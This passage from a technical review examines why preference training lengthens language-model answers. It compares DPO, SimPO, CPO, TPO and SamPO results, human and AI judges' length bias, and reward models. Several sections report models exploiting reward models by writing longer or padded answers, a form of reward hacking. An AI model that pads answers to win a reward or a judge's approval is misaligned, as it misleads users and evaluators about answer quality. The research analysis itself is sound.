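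But a model that assigns high probability to long answers does not necessarily write them. Meng and colleagues caution that the correlation between length and probability doesn't fully reflect generated length, since models trained with DPO show a higher correlation than those trained with SimPO but write answers of similar or slightly shorter length. The difference was sometimes larger on AlpacaEval, where DPO's answers were 21%, 18% and 12% shorter than SimPO's in three settings and 3% longer in a fourth.

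A model can make long answers more predictable by settling on stock phrases, which raises the average log-probability without changing how often it chooses a long answer. The correlations therefore support the first step of the hypothesis, that a summed loss inflates the probability of individual long strings, but they don't show that long answers as a class gain probability.

### Several losses on the same pairs

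CPO is the summed reference-free loss with an SFT term added. Meng and colleagues write that its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, but their detailed results show a difference that large only for Mistral-Instruct. Across their four settings, CPO's answers were on average 26% longer on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. This average is uncertain because two of their tables label different scores as CPO's for Llama-3-Base, so the length listed for that model may belong to another method. Without Llama-3-Base, CPO's answers were 21% longer on AlpacaEval and 31% longer on Arena-Hard.

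Comparing CPO with DPO is more useful for testing the hypothesis. Both losses sum over tokens, but only DPO subtracts the score gap that exists before training. The table shows average AlpacaEval lengths, in characters, for the three models with consistent results. For the last column, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to pick the chosen and rejected answers for Llama-3-Instruct.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, new labels |
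|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 914 | 1,676 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| DPO (summed, with reference) | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,883 | 2,000 |
| CPO (summed, no reference) | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,166 | 2,086 |
| SLiC-HF (summed, no reference) | 1,525 | 2,088 | 1,977 | 1,938 |
| RRHF (averaged, no reference) | 1,630 | 1,927 | 1,805 | 1,700 |
| SimPO (averaged, no reference) | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,825 | 1,777 |

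CPO's answers were longer than DPO's in every column, by 4% to 79%. SLiC-HF's were longer in three of the four, by at most 15%. RRHF is similar to SLiC-HF but compares averages instead of sums, and it produced shorter answers in three columns here and in all four on Arena-Hard. The hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern.

SimPO is the main exception. Although it averages over tokens, it produced longer outputs than DPO with both Mistral models, and longer outputs than any other loss in the table with Mistral-Base. The researchers also tuned each method separately for performance, so the learning rate, $\beta$ and the weight of any SFT term differ between rows, and any of them could affect length.

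The last two columns show the reverse experiment, which changes the reward model and keeps the losses the same. Replacing the reward model changed the average length by no more than 6% for any loss. Within each column, the longest average was 20% to 23% above the shortest. CPO produced the longest outputs under both sets of labels, while RRHF and SimPO produced the shortest. SimPO's $\beta$ and margin also changed, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but the choice of loss clearly affected length more than the choice of reward model here.

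That may be because neither judge had much opportunity to favour length. All the candidate answers came from the same model, so they were probably similar in length. The data seem to have mattered more for the Mistral models. DPO lengthened answers by 62% for Mistral-Base, whose chosen answers were usually longer, and by 8% for Mistral-Instruct, whose pairs were balanced. Mistral-Base's answers were also much shorter to begin with, so they had more room to grow.

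### Normalizing DPO

If the reference model already corrects for a long answer's low starting score, DPO should gain little from length normalization when the pairs are balanced in length. Meng and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Normalizing DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral-Base, whose pairs are length-biased, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-Instruct. The reference-free loss needed normalization in both cases.

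This is some of the best evidence that a summed reference-free loss has a problem separate from biased data. But it concerns quality, and Meng and colleagues don't report the lengths of the normalized DPO models' answers. The two cases differ in the starting model as well as the pairs.

Lu and colleagues tested a normalized version of DPO that averages the token log-ratios in each answer and then multiplies by the mean length of the two answers, which keeps the scores on roughly their original scale. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO raised the average answer length from 262 tokens to 372, and the normalized version raised it to 283. Normalization therefore removed about four-fifths of the increase, without the large change of scale that complicates the SimPO experiment.

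Paraphrases probably do not explain most of that difference, because DPO already subtracts the starting gap. The number of terms in the gradient is a more plausible explanation. Normalization might also have offset the bias in the data, because UltraFeedback's chosen answers are usually longer and averaging reduces the weight of each of their tokens.

### Pairs sorted by length

Lu and colleagues also varied the data by taking two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 on each subset with DPO and again with SamPO, their variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers.

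Lu and colleagues tracked the implicit reward, here the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one, on the same test set for every model. Training on pairs with longer chosen answers produced a similar trend to training on the full dataset. When the models were trained on pairs with shorter chosen answers, the reward collapsed under DPO but recovered and became positive under SamPO.

The models' abilities followed the same pattern. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Tulu 2 scored 49.7 before this training.

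| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The largest drop was on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum word count. The model followed 37% of these instructions before training and 6% after DPO on pairs with shorter chosen answers. With SamPO on the same pairs, it followed 34%, so the drop must depend on the loss as well as the data.

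Lu and colleagues don't report how long these models' answers were, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DPO shortens answers when the chosen ones are shorter, which is the most important question. A model might fail many of IFEval's instructions because it had learned to write very briefly or because it had started to produce nonsense.

The collapse in reward is also ambiguous. Lu and colleagues interpret it as DPO failing to recognize good short answers. But a model that had correctly learned to prefer short answers would also get a low reward if most chosen answers in the test set are longer, as they are in UltraFeedback as a whole. In that case, DPO would be fitting its data. SamPO's recovery suggests that this isn't the full explanation, though SamPO could also have learned less about length because it compares equal numbers of tokens.

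The two subsets may also differ in more than length. When a judge prefers the shorter of two answers, the longer one may contain a serious mistake, so a model trained on the subset with shorter chosen answers could learn something different about content. Shortening randomly selected answers without changing their quality would avoid this problem, but sorting existing pairs does not.

SamPO samples equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, which mainly changes how many terms each answer contributes. Its benefit therefore supports the explanation based on token counts, and also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that chosen answers tend to lose probability when the rejected answer is much longer.

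### The starting model and repetition

Lu and colleagues found that DPO on the full UltraFeedback dataset added 110 tokens to Tulu 2's average answer, and that answers kept getting longer over three passes through the data. Under SamPO, length was more stable and ended at 339 tokens. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data, DPO barely changed the average, from 421 tokens to 422, while SamPO reduced it to 375.

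The same loss and pairs can lengthen one model's answers by 42% and leave another's unchanged. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was stable because its developer had already trained it extensively with SFT, RLHF and DPO. Llama 3 also started with much longer answers than the other model, so UltraFeedback's longer chosen answers may have had less effect on its length.

They also varied $\beta$ for SamPO with this Llama model, using one pass through the data. Answers averaged 424 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$ and 317 at $\beta = 0.01$, whereas reward hacking of length should make answers longer as $\beta$ falls. This is weak evidence about DPO, since SamPO is designed to prevent such hacking, but it shows that weakening the constraint to stay close to the reference model does not always lengthen answers.

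The differences are largest for Pythia-2.8B, a small model that had no chat training before these experiments. Lu and colleagues trained it on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about dialogues, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with each preference objective. Its answers averaged 250 tokens after DPO, 113 after SamPO and 15 after SimPO. The SimPO model often wrote little more than "Sure!".

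The program stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which weakens these numbers as evidence that DPO causes verbosity. An average of 250 means that most of DPO's answers hit the limit, so we don't know how long they would have been. The program also always picked the most likely next token, which makes loops more common. In one of the paper's examples from a separate summarization task, the DPO model repeated the same few sentences until it ran out of space. DPO's long answers may therefore come partly from a failure to stop, which is a different problem from a preference for detail.

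On that summarization task, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens versus 54), so equalizing the number of tokens does not always shorten the output. None of these runs varied the number of acceptable wordings, so they can't show whether paraphrases contributed.

### A summed loss without long answers

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest counterexample to the claim that summed losses cause verbosity in *Triple Preference Optimization*. Their method, TPO, combines the summed reference-free loss with SFT on a third, "gold" answer, which is usually better than the chosen one. They trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on 5,000 to 60,000 examples and compared TPO with DPO, SimPO, CPO and several other methods.

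Saeidi and colleagues found that models trained with TPO gave answers to Arena-Hard questions that were among the three shortest in every setting they compared. Short gold answers can't explain this, because in the UltraFeedback experiments the gold answers were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected answers. They conclude that summing over tokens does not by itself make a model verbose.

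Their experiment rules out the strongest version of that claim, but it doesn't show that summing has no effect on length. TPO used $\beta = 0.01$, which greatly weakens the advantage of long chosen answers. With the 171-nat gap estimated earlier between typical 300-token and 100-token answers, a pair starts with a weight of 0.85 if the longer answer is chosen and 0.15 if it is rejected. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would be almost exactly 1 and 0.

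The SFT term probably also helps to keep answers short. Saeidi and colleagues give this explanation, and Lu and colleagues' results support it. Adding an SFT term to DPO cut Tulu 2's average answer from 372 tokens to 308, and Pythia's answers on HH-RLHF from 250 to 41. SFT keeps training the model on how long its examples are and where they end, which a contrastive loss alone does not.

An SFT term doesn't always prevent long answers, since CPO has one and still produces them. CPO is the special case of TPO in which the gold answer and the chosen answer are the same. Saeidi and colleagues found that CPO's contrastive part lowered the probability of the chosen answer while its SFT part pushed it up. TPO's separate gold answer reduces this conflict and may give the model a more consistent training signal about length.

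They also tested TPO-L, which averages the contrastive scores over tokens and adds a target margin. When they trained models from scratch on preference data instead of starting from a finished chat model, TPO-L produced shorter answers than TPO at every dataset size except the smallest. This suggests that summing the scores in TPO did add some length.

Saeidi and colleagues list $\beta = 0.01$ for both TPO and TPO-L on the Llama 3 base models, which complicates the comparison. If answers have about 300 tokens, averaging over tokens makes the contrastive term's gradient hundreds of times weaker, so TPO-L becomes close to plain SFT on the gold answers. The difference in length could therefore come from weaker contrastive training rather than from averaging itself. They also found that larger margins in TPO-L made answers longer, so averaging alone did not fully control length.

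Neither method changes how many ways an answer can be worded. The results show that a small $\beta$ and a good set of SFT examples can keep answers short under a summed loss. That is compatible with a weak paraphrase effect, a weak token-count effect or neither.

### An entropy bonus during training

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus could provide a more direct test, because the bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over many wordings. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They kept the general training procedure but replaced the usual KL penalty with the bonus.

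But they divide the bonus by answer length, which removes the incentive that the hypothesis is about. Suppose a typical token carries 0.8 nats of free choice and each nat adds 0.1 to the reward. A 25-token summary would then get a bonus of 2 and a 50-token summary a bonus of 4, but after division by length both would get 0.08.

The program also stopped every summary at 53 tokens, and Çağatan and Akgün don't report average lengths. They measured stability instead. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all the models trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimized, meaning the reward model's score rose while the summaries got worse. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The bonus tended to grow in failed runs and shrink in successful ones.

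They then reversed its sign, rewarding the model for being more predictable. This prevented over-optimization in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate, but no setting they tried gave stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Rewarding variety evidently contributed to the smallest model's failure. But the bonus was averaged over tokens, so it favoured less predictable wording, including nonsense, at any length. The failure therefore isn't evidence that the number of paraphrases makes answers longer. They also ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes are hard to interpret.

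### Varying the number of wordings

None of these experiments varies the number of paraphrases while holding length fixed. Researchers could do so by training a small model on an artificial language in which every word has the same number of one-token synonyms. They could then give the language 1, 4 or 16 synonyms per word without changing the number of tokens or points in an answer. If they trained on balanced pairs with the summed reference-free loss, the share of long answers should rise with the number of synonyms. Under DPO, that share should change much less.

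A word with 16 synonyms is harder to predict than a word with none, so its tokens would produce larger gradients. An increase in length could still come from those gradients rather than from probability spreading across paraphrases.

Using several paraphrases per pair would help separate the objective from the data. Suppose a prompt has one short answer and one long answer, and each comparison appears twice, once with each answer marked as chosen. The long answer has the same wording in all 64 comparisons in one version of the data, and 64 different wordings of equal length in the other. The starting model, lengths and labels are the same for both versions.

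The summed reference-free loss is lowest when every string in the data has the same probability. With one long wording, the long and short strings would be equally probable, but with 64, the long strings together would have 98.5% of the total probability of the strings in the data. DPO would instead preserve the reference model's proportions in both versions.

Both versions have the same number of tokens, so token count alone can't predict the difference. Gradients would start at similar sizes too, but a repeated string would become predictable sooner, so researchers would need to track gradient sizes during training. They would also need to measure the total probability of each answer class and count loops separately from coherent long answers.

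A negative result would be harder to interpret. If training on one wording raises the probability of all the others, the first version could already lengthen answers as much as the second. With the artificial language, researchers could check this by listing every wording and measuring how much each update changes its probability.

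## Longer answers and the preferences of people and AI judges

Changing the loss can change answer length even when the preference labels stay the same, but the labels may also favor longer answers. If people and AI judges usually choose the longer of two answers, a model trained on their choices will tend to write more, regardless of how many ways each answer can be worded. The judges may be right to choose longer answers, because these usually contain more than short ones. Their preference is a length bias only if they still choose the longer answer when the extra text adds nothing.

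### The same content at two lengths

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by changing an answer's length while trying to keep its content fixed. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

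People chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority (33.7%), while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. If people had no preference, they would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time.

However, the raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people voting at random would score about the same (75% if they never called a tie). The overall preference for shorter versions is still fairly clear, but the verdict on any single pair is unreliable.

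The longer versions may also have lost for reasons other than length. In one sample pair, the short answer has "reduces stress", while the long one has "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress" and adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Raters could have disliked the stilted wording, and the content wasn't quite the same. They also had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than someone voting in the middle of a chat.

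### Votes on ordinary answers

People's votes look very different when nobody controls the content. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated the effect of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the site's chatbots. In simplified form, the chance that model A's answer beats model B's is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \, \frac{T_A - T_B}{T_A + T_B}\right)$$

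Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the token counts of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of relative length on votes. Dividing by the total token count gives a 20-token difference more weight when the answers are short. The fraction is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The full version also counts headings, bold phrases and lists.

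Length had a larger effect on votes than any of these formatting features. After the researchers controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking based on votes people cast during their own conversations with chatbots. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

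These regressions can't show that length itself caused people to vote for longer answers. Li and colleagues point out that an answer with worked reasoning may be both longer and better, and their method would attribute some of the effect of that quality to length. One of Scale AI's results suggests that this is a real problem, because users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load, even after the regression controlled for length and formatting. Few people enjoy waiting, so users were probably responding to something associated with loading time, such as better answers from slower models or an impression of careful thought. The preference for longer answers could also reflect something other than length.

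Expert judges also tend to choose longer answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. Winning answers were systematically longer, but clinicians rated about half of the longer answers as failing on accuracy, compared with 24% of the shorter ones. The figures for harmlessness were similar. Harder cases probably explain part of this difference, since failures were also more common when the question was long.

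The clinicians rarely chose an answer they rated as worse. In 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, they chose the less accurate answer 2.1% of the time and the more harmful one 4.0% of the time. The two answers had equal ratings much more often, in 37% of comparisons for accuracy and 42% for harmlessness, so those votes must have depended on something else.

Elhassan and colleagues suggest that surface features explain the clinicians' choices. A regression on length, clarity and completeness fitted those choices slightly better than one on accuracy and harmlessness (scores of 0.588 and 0.551, where 0 means the features don't help predict the choices). But clarity and completeness are real merits, and the study doesn't isolate the contribution of length. Combining the two sets of features raised the score only to 0.731, which indicates that they overlap heavily. The study is good evidence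 that winning answers were longer, but it only weakly supports the claim that clinicians rewarded padding.

### Fuller answers and padded answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison. It compared GPT-4's ordinary answers to the AlpacaEval questions with those it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. The 25 human raters, who all worked in technology and knew about language models, chose the concise answers over the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. The results were similar with GPT-4 as judge, at 16.0% and 65.8%.

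The prompts for concise and detailed answers changed how much content GPT-4 included as well as how many words it used. This probably explains why the results differ so much from those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters usually rejected the longer version. People seem to prefer longer answers only when the extra length adds content.

How much detail people want also depends on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and complex ones only when the subject requires them. A general preference for detail could still produce verbosity if a model learns to give long answers from questions that need them, then does the same for questions that don't.

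Statistical corrections for length don't separate fuller answers from padded ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, far above the 10.8% they had when people judged them. The correction is meant to set length aside, so this gap isn't necessarily an error. But the correction removes the value of whatever the concise answers left out, along with any bias toward length.

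### AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges because they are much cheaper than people. In an early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written for the same creative-writing prompts. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

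They then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people also tended to choose the longer answer. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. A score for this gap, which is zero when the two rates are equal, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

The score alone doesn't show that a judge favors longer answers more than people do. Suppose people and the judge each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. The judge will then agree with people 60% of the time when they choose the longer answer and 40% of the time when they choose the shorter one. This is a gap of 0.2, even though the judge and the people have the same preference for length.

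Dubois and colleagues give better evidence that an AI judge favored length more than people did. Correcting AlpacaEval's judge for length raised the correlation between its ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. If the judge had shared the voters' preference for length, the correction should have made the two rankings less alike. Borisov and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) on questions that needed no calculation, in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short alternative was right.

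*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five newer judges could tell padding from useful detail. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and an expanded version meant to add no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. A judge's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge with no preference scores zero. For another 25 questions, the judges compared complete answers, averaging 485 words, with the same answers cut to about 40% of their length.

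The table shows the bias under three sets of instructions. The first called for only a verdict, the second called for step-by-step reasoning, and the third also called for scores on a list of criteria and a second comparison with the answers in the opposite order. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer under the first set.

| Judge | Simple | With reasoning | With reasoning and criteria | Complete answer chosen |
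|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple instructions, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. The last column is most informative for GPT-4o and Claude, because a judge could also score 100% there by always choosing the longer answer. These two didn't favour length in the first test, so they must have recognized that the cut answers were incomplete.

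Claude's preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance, since a score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be padded was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever answer was actually longer as the long one, so the scores measure a preference for length more than a preference for padding. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

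The instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers and reversed Claude's preference. A judge that lists the points in each answer may find more to list in the longer one. The criteria in the third set included completeness and depth of reasoning, which could also favour longer answers. A developer who uses an AI judge to label preference pairs can therefore add or remove pressure toward length by changing the instructions.

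Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. When the content was the same, all five favoured answers with headings, lists and bold text over plain prose, with scores from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Long answers often have more formatting, so a study that does not control for formatting can overestimate the effect of length.

### Desirability and information mass

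Hu and colleagues explain AI judges' preference for long answers by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

The first part, $D$, is desirability, the probability that the judge will find the answer acceptable. It reflects properties such as correctness and consistency, and by definition does not depend on length. The second, $H$, is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. In this account, longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

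To test the role of desirability, they changed GPT-4's answers in ways that kept the entropy about the same. Pasting an answer three times in a row left its entropy unchanged, but the repeated answer lost to the ordinary one more often than it won. Answers that were illogical, biased or full of unrelated details also lost. They then had GPT-4 answer the same questions in five length ranges and again used GPT-4 as the judge. Its ordinary answers, the baseline in the table, averaged 364 words.

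| Average words | Entropy | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.62 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.63 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with entropy until the last row, where it falls. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers are less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but they don't measure desirability independently of the win rate. The formula can therefore fit almost any result, because one can call a long answer informative if it wins and undesirable if it loses.

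The formula also resembles the training goal of reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours answers that can be worded in many ways. If information mass counted wordings, a judge that preferred more of it would favour the same answers. Whether it counts them depends on which entropy the researchers calculated.

In information theory, conditional entropy measures how widely a model's possible answers vary in both meaning and wording. For a single answer, the corresponding quantity is its negative log-probability. A sentence that names one of 50 equally likely US states in a fixed wording adds $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. A pleasantry with 50 equally likely wordings also adds 3.9 nats, although the reader learns nothing from it. By this measure, paraphrase multiplicity would raise information mass. The copying test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a repeated passage is easy to predict and adds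 little entropy from either meaning or wording.

But Hu and colleagues used a different quantity, von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. When researchers apply it to text, they usually build a matrix from the vectors that a language model computes for the tokens and scale it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

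This measure is high when the vectors point in many different directions and low when they are similar. It depends only on the text the judge sees, so the number of other ways to word the same answer doesn't affect it.

The measured entropy also doesn't grow the way a count of wordings would. Between the first and last rows of the table, the answers become about six times as long but the entropy rises by only a quarter, whereas the logarithm of the number of wordings would grow roughly in proportion to length.

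Von Neumann entropy is an imperfect measure of information. A change of subject or a more varied vocabulary can spread the vectors out without adding useful information. The answers full of unrelated details had about the same entropy, and therefore about the same information mass, as the ordinary ones, but the judge usually rejected them.

A judge reads only one wording of each answer, so the number of possible wordings can affect its verdict only through something visible in the text, such as varied phrasing. Researchers could test for this effect by extending the same answer in two ways, to equal length. One version would add useful facts that can be worded in few ways, such as a list of train times, and the other would add padding that can be worded in many ways. A judge that rewards information should prefer the train times if the question calls for them.

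### From preferences to the length of trained answers

Length accounts for only part of what judges reward in preference-trained models. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of Tulu 2 before and after DPO, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer. DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points against GPT-4's ordinary answers, and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against GPT-4 answers of similar length to the model's own. Most of the gain remained, although the comparison is rough because the length-matched answers were also easier to beat.

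Even a mild preference for length can have a large effect after training. Suppose the lengths of a reference model's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. When judges compare two of these answers and one is 100 tokens longer, they choose the longer one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward of about 0.4 for every additional 100 tokens.

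The chosen answers would then average only about 205 tokens and the rejected ones 195. SFT on the chosen answers would produce a model with the same average of about 205. The ideal DPO solution, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, shifts the average length by the variance in length times the reward per token, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is $2{,}500 \times 0.00405 / 0.1$, or about 101 tokens, which raises the average from 200 to 301. With $\beta = 0.05$, the average rises to about 403.

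The same labels can therefore lead to answers of 205, 301 or 403 tokens, depending on how the developer trains the model. The judges' preference pushes the model toward longer answers, but it doesn't determine how much longer they get. This calculation doesn't include the number of wordings, so a model can write answers much longer than those in its data without any paraphrase effect.

The calculation also assumes that the preference continues at lengths the judges rarely saw. Only about 2% of the reference model's answers would exceed 300 tokens, so the labels would provide little evidence about 400-token answers. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length reversed somewhere above 700 words. Labels on much shorter answers could not reveal such a limit, and a model trained on them might exceed it.

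## Reward models and the exploitation of length

In RLHF, a reward model first learns to imitate the judges, and the language model then learns to score well with the reward model. Both stages can enlarge a mild preference for longer answers.

### How a small tilt grows

The previous section's example of the second stage leads to a general rule. If each extra token adds $c$ to the hidden score and answer lengths have variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal solution lengthens answers by $c\sigma^2/\beta$. When judges compare two of the original answers, the chosen one is longer than the rejected one by about $c\sigma^2$ tokens on average. Therefore

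$$\text{increase in average length} \approx \frac{\text{chosen length} - \text{rejected length}}{\beta}$$

This is why a 10-token difference in that example lengthened answers by about 100 tokens. The rule applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model because they have the same ideal solution.

The first stage can make length dominate a reward model's scores even if length has little influence on judges. Suppose the longer answer wins 55.7% of comparisons, and the reward model learns only this preference. It then scores the longer answer only 0.23 higher, but its scores depend entirely on length. This is a risk because length is much easier to learn than accuracy.

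### Reinforcement learning on three datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has about 20,000 human-labeled examples of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by website users' upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies from a language model told to be helpful or unhelpful, so its labels come from the instructions.

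To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, "A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. It also used simulated judges to compare each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from, on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
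|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

WebGPT answers more than doubled in length and ended up well above the 169-token average of the preference data. The estimate that 2% of the gain came from features other than length is rough, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it, which left little to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers grew only to 120 tokens and that share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's answers started close to the length limit, which probably explains why more of their gain came from other features.

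For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{T}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here $T$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Models trained on this formula did about as well as models trained on the learned rewards.

The simulated judges' preferences didn't depend on length alone. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers to each WebGPT question gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. When trained without the KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and had a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the model has to lengthen its answers with description.

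The longest-of-eight comparison also shows why a KL penalty does little to limit length. Picking one of eight samples produces a KL divergence from the starting model of at most $\ln 8 - 7/8$, or 1.2 nats. At the standard coefficient of 0.04, making WebGPT answers 41% longer in this way would incur a penalty of only 0.05, while PPO raised the reward by 0.82. The starting model already writes long answers some of the time, so making them more common requires little change to its distribution.

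### Balancing the labels

Singhal and colleagues then tested whether unbalanced labels were the cause. They discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was chosen about half the time. The table gives results before and after balancing. The correlations are between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer chosen, original labels | Reward model accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO |
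|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 230 → no result |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 |

On Stack, balancing produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the labels caused the growth in length there. On WebGPT, the reward model was barely better than chance after balancing, which suggests that it had previously learned little except length.

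RLCD is the puzzle. Its reward model still strongly favoured length after balancing, and PPO still lengthened answers from 59 tokens to 82. A formula in Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), *Reward Bias Substitution*, offers a possible explanation. If a reward is a weighted sum of several features, and those features are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, the ideal solution shifts their averages by

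$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

where $c$ lists the weights and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances. Length therefore increases if the reward favours anything that tends to accompany it.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 for each unit of detail and nothing for length. In the reference model's answers, length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, detail has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and their correlation is 0.6, so their covariance is 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers become $30 \times 0.2 / 0.1 = 60$ tokens longer. This can happen even if balancing has removed the link between length and being chosen in the labelled pairs, because length and detail are still correlated in the answers that the language model samples during training.

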